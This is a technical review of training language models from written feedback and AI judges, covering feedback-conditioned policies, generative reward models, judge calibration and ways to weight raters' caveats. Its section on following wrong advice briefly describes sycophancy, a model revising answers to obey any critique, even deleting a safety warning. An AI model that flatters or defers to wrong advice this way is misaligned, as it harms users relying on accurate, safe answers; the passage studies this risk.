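A 235-billion-parameter model wrote all the critiques used to train an 8-billion-parameter model. The scalar baseline had no access to the larger model's knowledge, so part of the gain may come from that knowledge. Song and colleagues partly addressed this by replacing each critique with a sentence that said only whether the answer was correct. Self-distillation then worked less well on both tasks they tried. The content of the critiques evidently mattered, but critiques from a less knowledgeable writer might not have helped.

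### Feedback as part of the prompt

A feedback-conditional policy keeps all of the text. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a model to produce an answer $o$ given both a question $x$ and the feedback $c$ that the answer received. In the offline stage, the developer collects answers and feedback, puts each piece of feedback before its question, and trains the model to maximise

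$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(o \mid x, c)\big]$$

Bad answers stay in the data, because the model learns them as the kind of answer that attracts criticism. To get a good answer later, the user or developer puts favourable feedback in the prompt. With enough training data, the model should then follow Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(o \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, o)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model and $p(c \mid x, o)$ is the chance that the answer would receive that feedback.

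In an invented example, a chatbot writes the tidy ibuprofen answer 80% of the time and the cautious one 20% of the time. Pharmacists would write "accurate and safe" about the tidy answer 10% of the time and about the cautious one 90% of the time. After training on their feedback, the chatbot should write the cautious answer with probability $0.18/(0.18 + 0.08)$, or 69%, when given that comment. Keeping the full text doesn't correct uninformed judgements, however. If novices wrote the feedback and praised the tidy answer 60% of the time and the cautious one 40%, the same calculation gives 14%, which is below the original 20%.

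In the online stage, the model answers new questions with favourable feedback already in the prompt. A critic comments on each answer, and the model trains on the answer paired with its new comment. If the critic finds fault, the model learns to associate that sort of answer with criticism.

Luo and colleagues tested this on a model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied both the written feedback and the scores for GRPO. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests and three general reasoning tests.

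| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Correct answers only | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Written feedback, offline | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Written feedback, offline then online | 38.7 | 47.8 |

Offline training on written feedback did slightly worse than training on correct answers. After the online stage, it roughly tied with the best score-based method on both sets of tests. A lead of 0.3 points is too small to count as a win, especially as the researchers' choice of settings made a bigger difference. The same method reached only 35.3 in mathematics when each round of answers covered fewer questions.

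The method still relied on some scoring. The researchers kept only questions that the original model had answered both correctly and incorrectly, and they used GPT-5-nano's scores to select the favourable comments. They also had to remove comments about length, because when the prompt asked for answers that a critic would call concise, the answers grew shorter with each round and training became unstable.

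Luo and colleagues list uncertain feedback, such as "I'm not sure, maybe try again?", as something that scores handle badly. They had GPT-5-nano imitate both ordinary users and professional reviewers, and one imitated user was "not completely sure about the logic" of an answer. This is the closest thing to a caveat in any of these experiments, but the doubt was simulated. Training on user-style feedback gave a result of 32.8 in mathematics, compared with 35.3 for reviewer-style feedback. The two styles also differed in detail and precision, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of doubt.

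### Learning to take a hint

In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that makes better use of feedback during a conversation, whereas Song and colleagues wanted one that no longer needs feedback. They paired a student model with a teacher, which could be the same model but had access to the correct solution or the results of hidden software tests. The student tried a problem, the teacher gave a hint, and the student tried again. The student received a reward of 1 for a right answer within the permitted number of turns and 0 otherwise. Their checks flagged the teacher for revealing the solution in about 0.3% of cases.

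Before this training, the models often failed to use good advice. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash received a precise correction to its mathematics and twice repeated the same wrong answer. After training on mathematics, it averaged 38.9% with a teacher's help on three unrelated kinds of problem, compared with 31.9% for both the original model and one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers. It also gained about five points on average over ten multi-turn tasks without a teacher, such as Wordle and mazes, but got worse at editing code.

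Ordinary reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on solutions improved the first answers of Gemma 3, a smaller model, about as much as the new method did, so these results don't show that training on text beats training on scores for first answers. The new method did better only over later turns, as the teacher gave more hints. The reward still came from an automatic check, and all the feedback came from a model that knew the answer.

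Klissarov and colleagues then also trained the student to predict the teacher's hints, much as in feedback modelling. Afterwards, the student could criticise and correct its own work, and it did better alone than with the teacher.

### Feedback while the answer is being written

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) makes written feedback part of how a chatbot answers. Some of the project's more than 7,000 annotators, who were spread across over 80 countries, wrote feedback on chatbot answers, and others edited the answers to follow it. NVIDIA then trained one model to write such feedback and another to make the edits. When a user asks a question, a chatbot drafts an answer, the feedback model comments on it, and the edit model revises it before the user sees it.

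This raised one strong chatbot's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, from 85.0 to 87.0. To test whether the feedback mattered, Wang and colleagues trained another edit model on the same drafts and edits without the feedback, and compared it with a model trained with feedback to the same stage. The model without feedback scored lower on Arena Hard (84.5 against 86.4) but higher on AlpacaEval, which has easier requests (67.4 against 64.4). Only the feedback differed, so this is a good test of what text adds, and the benefit seems to depend on how difficult the request is. A critic has little to say about a response to an easy request such as "How did US states get their names?" However, the gap on Arena Hard is small relative to its margin of error.

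NVIDIA also compared the system with a reward model that chose the best of 16 drafts. The feedback system won by 91.0 to 88.5, with both approaches generating about the same amount of text. But the feedback system also used the reward model to choose among its edited answers, so the comparison was between text plus scores and scores alone. NVIDIA's own annotators also compared the full system with the original chatbot, and judged its answer better for 16 requests, worse for 7 and about the same for 21. If neither were better, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would happen about 9% of the time.

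To get more useful advice, NVIDIA ranked the generated comments by how many words such as "however", "improve" and "but" they contained. This would be a poor way to filter caveats. If the feedback model had learned from raters to write "but I could not run the code", the word "but" would raise that comment's rank, even though the comment gives the edit model no fault to correct.

### What the critic knows

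The results conflict less once we account for what the critic knew. Written feedback helped most when the critic knew much more than the learner, either because it was a far larger model or because it could see the solution. When GPT-5-nano supplied both the text and the scores, text only matched scores. Many of GPT-5-nano's comments were also general, such as "correct and clear". In Xu and colleagues' theory, the big benefit comes from locating a mistake, and a comment like that adds little to a high score.

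So whether feedback is text or scores may matter less than who gives it. A pharmacist's comment on the ibuprofen answer could teach a chatbot something that thousands of novices' scores could not, but a pharmacist's scores would be valuable too. None of these studies compared experts' scores with novices' comments, though that comparison is closer to the choice a developer with a fixed budget has to make.

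Developers also don't have to choose between written feedback and scores. Scheurer and colleagues and NVIDIA got their best results by combining text with a reward model, and Song and colleagues kept the reward throughout. They used the text to find better answers and the scores to help select or reinforce them.

### Following wrong advice

These methods were built for critiques, which describe what to change in an answer, rather than caveats, which describe how far to trust the rater. A chatbot can revise an answer to follow "Mention the kidneys" but not "No medical background," although a developer could put caveats in the prompt, as Luo and colleagues did with feedback. A chatbot told "I did not check the dose" might respond to this gap in the rater's work by deleting a correct dose or adding a needless warning.

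Written feedback can do more harm than a score when the critique is wrong. Suppose a rater writes, "Drop the kidney warning, it's alarmist." A score from this rater would make the model slightly less likely to give the safer answer. A model that revises its answer to follow the written advice could remove the warning altogether and then train on the result.

Tayal and colleagues warn that models shown critiques during training may learn to follow them indiscriminately. They cite earlier research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, rather than an experiment on these training methods. Klissarov and colleagues raise the same worry about their own method. Their student model practised with a teacher that had access to the solution, so it had little incentive to learn when to doubt a hint.

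The comment in the prompt strongly affected how well Luo and colleagues' model answered. The model solved 68.5% of the MATH500 problems with a favourable comment and 17.1% with one calling the answer incoherent and incomplete. An ordinary version of the model scored about 77% with either comment. The trained model was meant to match its answers to the feedback, but this means that the wrong comment can make its answers much worse.

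NVIDIA deliberately trained its edit model to apply every comment. It removed feedback that the human editors had ignored. It also collected edits that followed the editor's own opinion instead of the feedback, and used them as examples of bad edits. This makes sense when editors are careless, and NVIDIA found that such edits often only deleted text. But the same standard would also count a pharmacist's edit as bad if the pharmacist refused to delete the kidney warning.

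A more cautious approach is to test advice before relying on it. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) describes a system that treats its inferences from feedback as provisional. In a film recommendation task with at most 20 attempts, it succeeded 73% of the time, compared with at most 42% for the prompting methods it was tested against. It also handled false inferences better than a version that simply accumulated inferences, provided it could reliably detect the false ones. A wrong inference about someone's taste in films can be detected quickly, but a reliable check on the advice to drop the kidney warning would have to come from a pharmacist or a trustworthy medical source.

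## Is the same information lost when the rater is an AI model?

Language models now do much of the rating that people did for InstructGPT. Liu and colleagues selected 26 million comparisons to train Skywork-Reward-V2, and the larger of their two selection stages used no human annotators. When a comparison needed a new label, several language models each voted on it more than once, and the researchers merged the votes into one winner. A 10–0 vote and a 6–4 vote could therefore produce the same training example.

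AI raters, usually called judges, often write more than people do. In the training setup of *Thinking Without Words* (2026), a judge scores each answer from 0 to 10 and explains the score in two to four sentences. The reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, needs only the score. The judge is told to look for "appropriate caveats when uncertain" in the answer, but it isn't asked for caveats about its own judging.

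### From critique to score

*Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) prints a typical prompt for a generative reward model. The prompt contains the user's request, two answers, and instructions to compare the answers, ignore their order and length, explain the reasoning, and finish with A or B in double square brackets. It has no option for a tie. A program can find the letter in the model's output and discard the rest. For the ibuprofen answers, the model might write that B mentions the kidneys, that the risk from a single dose is unclear, and that B is better, but training would use only the final "B".

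Some generative reward models produce a probability instead of a critique, a distinction drawn in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). GenRM, an early example from 2024 described in the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), asks a language model "Is the answer correct?" and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. A probability of 70% gives a reward of 0.7, which keeps some of the model's uncertainty but gives no reason for it.

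*Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) took another early approach, adding AI-written critiques to the data for an ordinary reward model. Critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised a small model's scores on two test sets. Wang and colleagues write in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that developers have since moved from prompting judges to fine-tuning them, and more recently to reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts.

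### Does writing first improve the verdict?

The strongest generative reward models of 2025 were good, but they did not clearly beat models that only output a score. Liu and colleagues collected these results, in which a dash means that no score was available:

| Reward model | Writes first? | RewardBench | Human preferences (PPE) | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1, 70 billion parameters | Yes | 93.3 | 66.3 | 82.7 | 60.0 |
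| EvalPlanner, 70 billion | Yes | 93.8 | – | 82.1 | 56.6 |
| RM-R1, 32 billion | Yes | 90.9 | – | 83.9 | – |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | No | 93.7 | 70.6 | 82.6 | 73.4 |

The Skywork model had a very large training set, so the table may reflect differences in data more than the effect of writing. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) has a judge write out its reasoning only when the model's internal signals indicate uncertainty. Its best version scored 79.2 on RM-Bench, which the paper calls state of the art, although J1 and RM-R1 had already scored higher.

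In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) made a closer comparison. They trained judges of creative writing in five sizes from one model family. Some reasoned before choosing between two stories, and others gave only a letter. A larger judge, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the labels and served as the standard.

The reasoning judges agreed with this standard more often at every size, though the gap varied. The researchers then used the judges to train story-writing models. In seven of eight matched settings, models trained with the letter-only judges wrote better stories at their peak, by the same standard. Their average lead across all eight settings was 126 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 67% of comparisons.

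This reversal is striking but uncertain. The standard was itself a letter-only judge, so it may have shared preferences with the other letter-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues used a different judge, it preferred the stories from letter-only training in 42 of 80 cases, close to even. In one setting, 94% of the stories by the letter-only judge's best writer opened with the same line. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, letter-only judges on labelled examples and reasoning judges by reinforcement learning.

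The judge's accuracy depended heavily on the training method. A judge with 4 billion parameters started at 60.0% accuracy and reached only 64.7% by imitating a larger model's written reasoning. It reached 83.2% when reinforcement learning rewarded correct verdicts. NVIDIA similarly found that learning to copy human justifications was a poor way to learn to judge.

### The most likely verdict and the average

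A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. When a judge is about to give a score, it therefore has a probability for each number, and software normally keeps only the most likely one. In this invented example, a judge scores the ibuprofen answers from 1 to 5:

| Answer | Chance of 2 | Chance of 4 | Chance of 5 | Most likely score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
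| A, tidy | 40% | 60% | 0% | 4 | 3.2 |
| B, cautious | 0% | 60% | 40% | 4 | 4.4 |

The most likely scores are tied, but B has the better average. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that two distributions can have the same most likely score but different averages.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two methods on judges without special training for this purpose. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. These are some of their results on RewardBench, as percentages:

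| Judge and task | Most likely, no explanation | Average, no explanation | Most likely, explanation first | Average, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, scoring each answer | 84.0 | 88.0 | 85.1 | 87.4 |
| GPT-4o, picking a winner | 89.7 | 90.5 | 88.4 | 88.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, scoring each answer | 72.2 | 79.3 | 69.6 | 72.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, picking a winner | 58.9 | 68.6 | 68.9 | 74.2 |

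Most of the gain in scoring comes from ties. Without explanations, GPT-4o's most likely scores were tied on 17% of pairs, and the average was right on 72% of those. Llama's were tied on 35% of pairs, and the average was right on 69% of those.

Asking for a brief explanation before the score often lowered accuracy, though it helped the smaller model pick winners. It also narrowed the distribution. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores fell from 0.103 to 0.039. The score tends to follow from the one line of argument the model has just written, so most of the doubt is gone before software reads the probabilities. Asking for the explanation afterwards doesn't help, because it will then justify the score already given. Wang and colleagues suggest generating a separate explanation for each possible verdict, which would at least show a developer the case for the verdict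 the model didn't give.

Probabilities also help when a judge favours whichever answer comes first. Suppose a judge gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and a 40% chance when B comes first. The two verdicts cancel out, but the probabilities average 65% for A. When Llama could choose A, B or a tie, combining the verdicts from both orders gave 56.7% accuracy, while combining the probabilities before choosing gave 73.1%.

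An average still discards the spread of possible scores. An answer certain to score 4 has the same average as one equally likely to score 3 or 5. One method in the study subtracts a penalty based on how far scores might fall below the average, which would leave the first answer at 4 and lower the second to about 3.3. This penalty raised accuracy on RewardBench by only 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Llama.

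These models are old by the standards of late 2026, but *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also found that using the distribution usually beats taking a single score. Its system combines the distributions of several judges, with weights that vary by example. It beat the strongest single judge in 12 of 16 tests. Wang and colleagues did not test whether averages make better training rewards, and the creative-writing results are a reason not to assume they do.

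### When more than one rating is defensible

A judge can also split its probability between two ratings because both are reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy, which arises when the criteria can be read in more than one way. A rater asked to judge whether the tidy ibuprofen answer is "misleading" might accept "yes" because it doesn't mention the kidneys and "no" because every sentence in it is true for most people. If the form allows only one rating, the rater has to choose between them.

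Suppose 40 of 100 people pick "yes" and 60 pick "no". If everyone considers only their own choice reasonable, 40% accept "yes". If 30% of those who picked "no" would also have accepted "yes", the figure is

$$0.40 + 0.3 \times 0.60 = 0.58$$

A developer who blocks answers that at least half of raters could reasonably call misleading would allow this one in the first case and block it in the second, even though the recorded ratings are identical. Guerdan and colleagues show that infinitely many patterns of acceptable ratings can fit the same forced choices.

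Developers usually validate an AI judge by checking how often it agrees with people, but this check can mislead when more than one rating is acceptable. A person and a judge may accept exactly the same ratings but pick different ones, which counts as disagreement. They may also pick the same rating but differ about which others are acceptable.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the effect with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. The judge chosen by its agreement on forced choices performed as much as 31% worse than the judge chosen by their method, which compares all the ratings that people and judges identify as reasonable. On a task about the fluency of summaries, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one common measure of agreement, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Picking GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error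 in that estimate.

The researchers collected multiple acceptable ratings only from the AI judges. For people, they tried a range of assumptions based on how the judges behaved. The 31% is therefore a worst-case estimate rather than a typical one.

Their remedies take little effort compared with the harm a bad choice of judge can do. A developer can add a clearly defined "tie" or "maybe" option, or ask raters to mark every rating they consider reasonable. When forced-choice ratings already existed, collecting both forced-choice ratings and ratings that allow several answers for 100 items recovered most of the benefit in their experiments.

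### Does a judge's stated confidence match its error rate?

A developer could ask the judge how sure it is. A judge is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80% of the verdicts to which it assigns 80% confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model's stated confidence, its word probabilities and its behaviour are different signals, and that one can be well calibrated while another isn't.

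*Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of measuring a judge's confidence. The researchers asked the judge to state its confidence as a number. They also ran it ten times and used the share of runs that agreed with the most common verdict. Their own method was a probe, a simple formula fitted to comparisons with known answers, which predicts from the model's internal activity whether a verdict is right.

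The table shows the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, as a range over six judges. Lower is better.

| Test | Stated confidence | Agreement over ten runs | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences (PPE) | 12.0–19.5 | 6.5–31.0 | 3.9–9.3 |
| Correctness (PPE) | 7.4–21.3 | 10.9–26.1 | 1.8–7.5 |
| JudgeBench (hard) | 10.7–26.3 | 10.5–25.9 | 4.8–13.5 |
| RewardBench (easier) | 0.7–7.8 | 3.1–24.9 | 6.7–19.0 |

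Stated confidence was generally too high on the harder tests. It did well on RewardBench probably because the questions are easy. A judge that always reports 95% confidence is off by only 1 point on a test where it gets 94% right, but by 35 points on one where it gets 60% right. The probe was too cautious on RewardBench. That is the safer error if a person reviews the doubtful cases, though it wastes that person's time.

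A developer could try to correct overconfidence with a formula, for example by treating every "90%" as 75%. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that the earlier studies it reviews had not tested whether a correction fitted to one task works on another. Judging by the gaps above, a correction fitted to JudgeBench would make most of these judges underconfident on RewardBench.

These experiments measured percentages, not remarks such as "I could not verify the dose". Radharapu and colleagues cite earlier work linking hedging language to uncertainty, and they had judges express uncertainty before the verdict so that the probe could use it. That is some reason to keep an AI judge's hedges, but not to take them literally, especially since some judges in Wu's study accepted choices they had not made.

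### Running the judge again

A developer who saved only the ibuprofen rater's choice cannot recover the caveat "No medical background". When the rater is an AI model, the developer can often run the same model on the same two answers again, then read its probabilities or, if those aren't available, count its verdicts over many runs. Neither method requires trusting what the model writes about itself.

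The doubt recovered this way still needs checking against known answers. For three of the six judges, agreement across ten runs predicted accuracy on human preferences less well than their stated confidence did. Repeated runs measure consistency, and a model that has wrongly learned that ibuprofen is harmless with lisinopril may choose the tidy answer all ten times. The probe did better on the hard tests, but fitting one requires access to the model's internal activity and thousands of comparisons with known winners.

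An AI judge's probability, like a rater's stated confidence, doesn't distinguish a near tie from a lack of knowledge. If a judge puts 55% on answer B, the developer could give the judge a reliable page on drug interactions and run it again. If the probability of B rises to 95%, the judge was probably missing information. If it stays at 55%, the answers may be close, or the page may not have covered the question.

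## How could raters' caveats be used in training?

A developer can rerun an AI judge to recover its doubts, but can rarely ask a human rater months later how sure they were about one comparison among thousands, so the developer has to rely on the comment the rater wrote at the time. Training works with numbers, so most uses of a comment like "No medical background. A reads better" start by converting it into fields that a program can read.

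### From a comment to fields

The ibuprofen rater's comment might produce these fields:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Judged | Readability |
| Not judged | Medical accuracy (inferred) |
| Reason | No expertise |
| Stated confidence | Not given |

The developer should leave the confidence field empty, because a rater who doesn't mention confidence hasn't claimed to be sure. The developer should also mark "medical accuracy" as an inference, since the rater never said they had ignored it.

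*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) is a well-documented example of this kind of extraction in medicine. It describes a program that read radiologists' reports on chest X-rays and marked each of 14 observations, mostly diseases, as "present", "absent" or "uncertain", or left it blank. The program searched for phrases from a list that radiologists had compiled, classified each mention by fixed rules, and then combined the mentions into one label for each observation. It looked for some expressions of doubt before it looked for denials. Otherwise, a rule that treats "exclude" as a denial would record a collapsed lung as absent when a radiologist wrote "cannot exclude pneumothorax", which expresses doubt.

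To check the program, two radiologists independently labelled 1,000 other reports and settled their disagreements by discussion. Across all the observations, the program's F1 score was 0.97 for detecting mentions, 0.95 for denials and 0.85 for uncertainty, which was the hardest to detect. The uncertainty score ranged from 0.94 for one condition to 0.29 for another, so the program did much worse on some conditions than its average suggests.

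A current language model would probably do better than rules from 2019, but a developer should test it in the same way. Suppose that in 50 of 1,000 comments, the rater admits not verifying a claim. A model finds 40 of these comments and wrongly flags 20 others. It classifies 97% of the comments correctly, but a model that never found a caveat would score 95%, so the F1 score, 0.73, is more informative.

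The test should include comments that only look like caveats, such as "Unclear what happened" in OpenAI's summarisation data, which criticises the summary. The developer can require the model to copy the words that support each field, and have a program confirm that they appear in the comment. The developer can also attach comments to unrelated prompts. If "A reads better" produces "no medical expertise" whenever the prompt is about drugs, the model is basing the caveat on the prompt's subject instead of the comment.

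The fields need to describe one comparison at a time. The 2026 paper *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* includes a broader profile of a rater, with headings for strictness, typical wording and uncertainty. According to the profile, this rater tends to be unsure about highly ambiguous questions. That may help predict the rater's behaviour, but it doesn't identify which ratings they guessed.

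### Five treatments of "uncertain"

Irvin and colleagues also measured what happened when they trained on the extracted doubts, which makes their study the closest available analogue to training on caveats. Their dataset has 224,316 X-rays of 65,240 patients. They trained image models to detect the 14 observations and compared five ways of handling an "uncertain" label:

| Treatment | What the model learned from an uncertain label | Rough equivalent for preferences |
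|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Nothing about that condition | Drop the doubtful choice |
| Zeros | The condition is absent | Reverse the choice |
| Ones | The condition is present | Count the choice in full |
| Self-training | The probability predicted by a model trained on the certain labels | Relabel the pair with a reward model trained on the other choices |
| Own class | "Uncertain" is a third possible outcome | Predict A, B or "could not judge" |

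They tested the models on X-rays from 200 patients, which three radiologists had read. Each score below is an AUC, the probability that a model ranks an X-ray with the condition above one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Condition | Labels marked uncertain | Ignore | Zeros | Ones | Self-training | Own class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 15.7% | 0.818 | 0.811 | 0.858 | 0.833 | 0.821 |
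| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 3.5% | 0.828 | 0.840 | 0.832 | 0.831 | 0.854 |
| Consolidation (filled air spaces) | 12.8% | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.937 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 6.2% | 0.934 | 0.929 | 0.941 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 5.0% | 0.928 | 0.931 | 0.934 | 0.932 | 0.936 |

No single way of handling doubts was best for every finding. Counting them as "present" gave the best result for atelectasis and the worst for consolidation. Irvin and colleagues attribute this to how radiologists write. "Possible atelectasis" usually meant that atelectasis was the most likely finding. Reports also often said "atelectasis versus consolidation", which the program marked as uncertain for both, and the radiologists who read the images often found atelectasis but no consolidation.

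For cardiomegaly, many doubtful cases were borderline, such as "minimal cardiac enlargement". Giving them their own class may have helped the model learn where the boundary was. In other reports, radiologists described the heart as "stable", which doesn't show whether it was enlarged. These explanations are plausible, though Irvin and colleagues proposed them after seeing the results.

The difference between the best and worst treatments was statistically significant only for atelectasis and cardiomegaly. Irvin and colleagues conclude that ignoring uncertain labels is not effective, but on the other three conditions it scored within 0.01 of the best treatment. Averaged over all five conditions, the treatments differ by less than 0.01, so a developer who looked only at the average would think the choice hardly mattered. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked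 the best saved versions of each model on the same 200 patients used to score them.

They then used the best treatment of the uncertain labels for each condition and tested the resulting model on 500 other patients. It did better than three radiologists on cardiomegaly, edema and pleural effusion, but all three beat it on atelectasis. This test didn't compare the treatments again. Researchers have kept looking for good ways to use the dataset's uncertain labels, including in *Interpreting chest X-rays via CNNs that exploit hierarchical disease dependencies* (2019) and *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images* (2025).

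For preference data, the main lesson is to try several ways of handling raters' doubts and report the results by subject and kind of doubt. The study can't show which way suits raters without expertise, because it covered experts' doubts about a patient's lungs, while "No medical background" is about the rater. It may be easier to borrow the answer options from the test set, where radiologists could choose "uncertain likely" or "uncertain unlikely" and so record both their doubt and which way they leaned.

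### One thousand medical ratings

The earlier example of raters who judge style instead of correctness also shows how much it can matter how a developer treats caveats. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 such ratings of medical answers, 700 of them with a truthful caveat about the rater's expertise. As before, informed raters choose the correct but clumsy answer 73% of the time, and uninformed raters choose it 27% of the time.

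| Treatment of the 700 | Share for the correct answer | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Count them in full | 41% | −0.37 |
| Record them as ties | 57% | 0.28 |
| Give them a weight of 0.2 | 58% | 0.34 |
| Drop them | 73% | 1.00 |
| Use them to train style alone | 73% | 1.00 |

Counting every label in full teaches the reward model to prefer the wrong answer. With a weight of 0.2, the 700 doubtful labels count as 140, and the share becomes

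$$\frac{300 \times 0.73 + 0.2 \times 700 \times 0.27}{300 + 140} = 0.58$$

That corrects the sign, but the gap is only a third of what informed raters alone would give. Dropping the 700 restores the full gap but leaves only 300 labels to learn from. The standard error of the 73% is then about 2.6 percentage points, so the smaller, cleaner dataset is clearly better for this purpose.

The ranking of treatments would change if the doubtful raters were merely noisy. If they chose the correct answer 60% of the time, dropping all their labels would waste some information about which answer is correct. OpenAI's finding that low-confidence labels were worth keeping fits this case. A developer therefore needs some comparisons with answers that experts have checked, to tell whether a caveat indicates noise or a consistent lean towards style.

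### Weights and soft labels

A developer can put a caveat into the loss in two ways:

$$\mathcal{L} = -w\,\big[\,z \log \sigma(\Delta) + (1-z)\log \sigma(-\Delta)\,\big]$$

Here $\Delta$ is the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. The weight $w$ sets how much the comparison counts, and the soft label $z$ is the developer's estimate of the probability that the chosen answer is better. Ordinary training sets both to 1.

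Lowering $w$ and lowering $z$ have different effects. Suppose a pair has only one rating, with a caveat. With $w = 0.2$ and $z = 1$, training pushes the scores apart more slowly, but the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. With $w = 1$ and $z = 0.6$, the loss is lowest at a gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, so training pulls the scores back together if the gap exceeds that.

A fixed weight for ratings with caveats is most likely to fail when informed raters are scarce, which is when the developer most needs it to work. In the medical example, any weight below 0.43 favors the correct answer. But if 900 of the 1,000 ratings had caveats, the weight would have to be below 0.11, and a weight of 0.2 would leave the correct answer with 43%.

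The uninformed raters choose the correct answer only 27% of the time, so an accurate soft label would set $z$ to 0.27, which nearly reverses their choices. The title of *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) lists three options for dealing with a rater. Flipping suits a rater who is reliably wrong, but here it would also reverse the correct labels on pairs where the better answer is tidier.

Most research on weighting estimates reliability from raters' choices rather than their comments. For example, *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each comparison has a hidden true preference and gives each rater a table of probabilities, such as how often the rater calls a tie when A is better. The method guesses the true preferences from the tables, updates the tables from the guesses, and repeats until both stop changing.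 A rater's reliability is the average probability of giving the right label.

Each comparison then gets a weight based on how far its reliable raters agree:

$$w = \tfrac12\Big(\tanh\frac{1-H}{\lambda} + 1\Big)$$

$H$ is 0 when the vote is unanimous and 1 when it splits evenly after adjusting for reliability, and $\lambda$ controls how sharply the weight rises with agreement. Huang and colleagues report better results than widely used methods. But their formula varies the weights only modestly, since an even split still gets a weight of one half and no comparison can get more than 1.

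They also leave tie votes out of $H$, reasoning that a tie usually represents uncertainty or indifference rather than disagreement. This is a sensible definition, but it means two votes for A and three ties count as perfect agreement, unless the method has already classified the pair as a tie and dropped it.

A more serious weakness is that any such method has to infer which raters are right from how much they agree with each other. In the medical example, the uninformed raters are the majority and mostly agree, so the method would probably rate them as reliable and the informed raters as unreliable. Caveats could help by giving the algorithm a better starting point than the majority view.

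Several other methods estimate reliability along with the model. *RE-PO* (2025) weights each label by its estimated probability of being correct. Xu, Ye and colleagues, in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the chance of a reversed label vary between comparisons. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, learn rewards and workers' reliability together from pairwise choices. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reports that learned weights on training examples work for reward models in various settings with real human preferences.

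*REALM* (2026) learns one expertise value for each rater without using any correct answers, and it ranked the raters correctly in all fifteen of its tests. For a reliable rater with a true value of 0.9, it estimated 0.81 to 0.99 on datasets with more than two possible answers, but only 0.28 on a dataset with two. Ordinary preference data also have two possible answers, so a developer who relies on choices alone could mistake a good rater for a bad one.

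Some evidence supports dropping doubtful labels when the rater is a small AI model. In one experiment from *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a model with 125 million parameters labelled Anthropic's comparisons, and a larger model was trained on those labels. On the harmlessness data, the larger model scored 72.3% with only the 30% of labels that had the highest confidence, 67.4% with all of them and 66.2% with human labels. On the combined data, the advantage of selection was smaller (67.7% against 65.9%). The title of *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), which covers whether to weight a whole panel of AI judges or only the most accurate ones, suggests the opposite approach.

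### Competence by subject

A single reliability score is too crude for a rater who knows about recipes but not drugs. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) treats a rater's competence as dependent on the question, so the developer has to choose both what to ask and whom to ask. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) describes earlier methods that estimate each rater's expertise on each topic.

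These estimates need a lot of data. A rater who completes 200 comparisons across 20 subjects has ten per subject. If they are right 70% of the time, the standard error for one subject is about 14 percentage points, so an average rater could easily look like an expert or a guesser. Caveats might help most when there are this few comparisons. If a rater writes "I have never studied pharmacology" on three drug questions, those caveats probably give the developer better information about the rater's reliability in that subject than their first ten choices would.

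A developer could also predict reliability from a rater's background. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) did this with PRISM and found that fluency in English had a small positive effect. Small average effects are a weak basis for discounting anyone's ratings, and doing so could underweight people whose preferences are different rather than unreliable.

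The main danger here is applying a rater's caveat too broadly. A rater who couldn't judge a drug interaction may know a good deal about nursing, so the developer has to decide whether to treat medicine as one subject or many.

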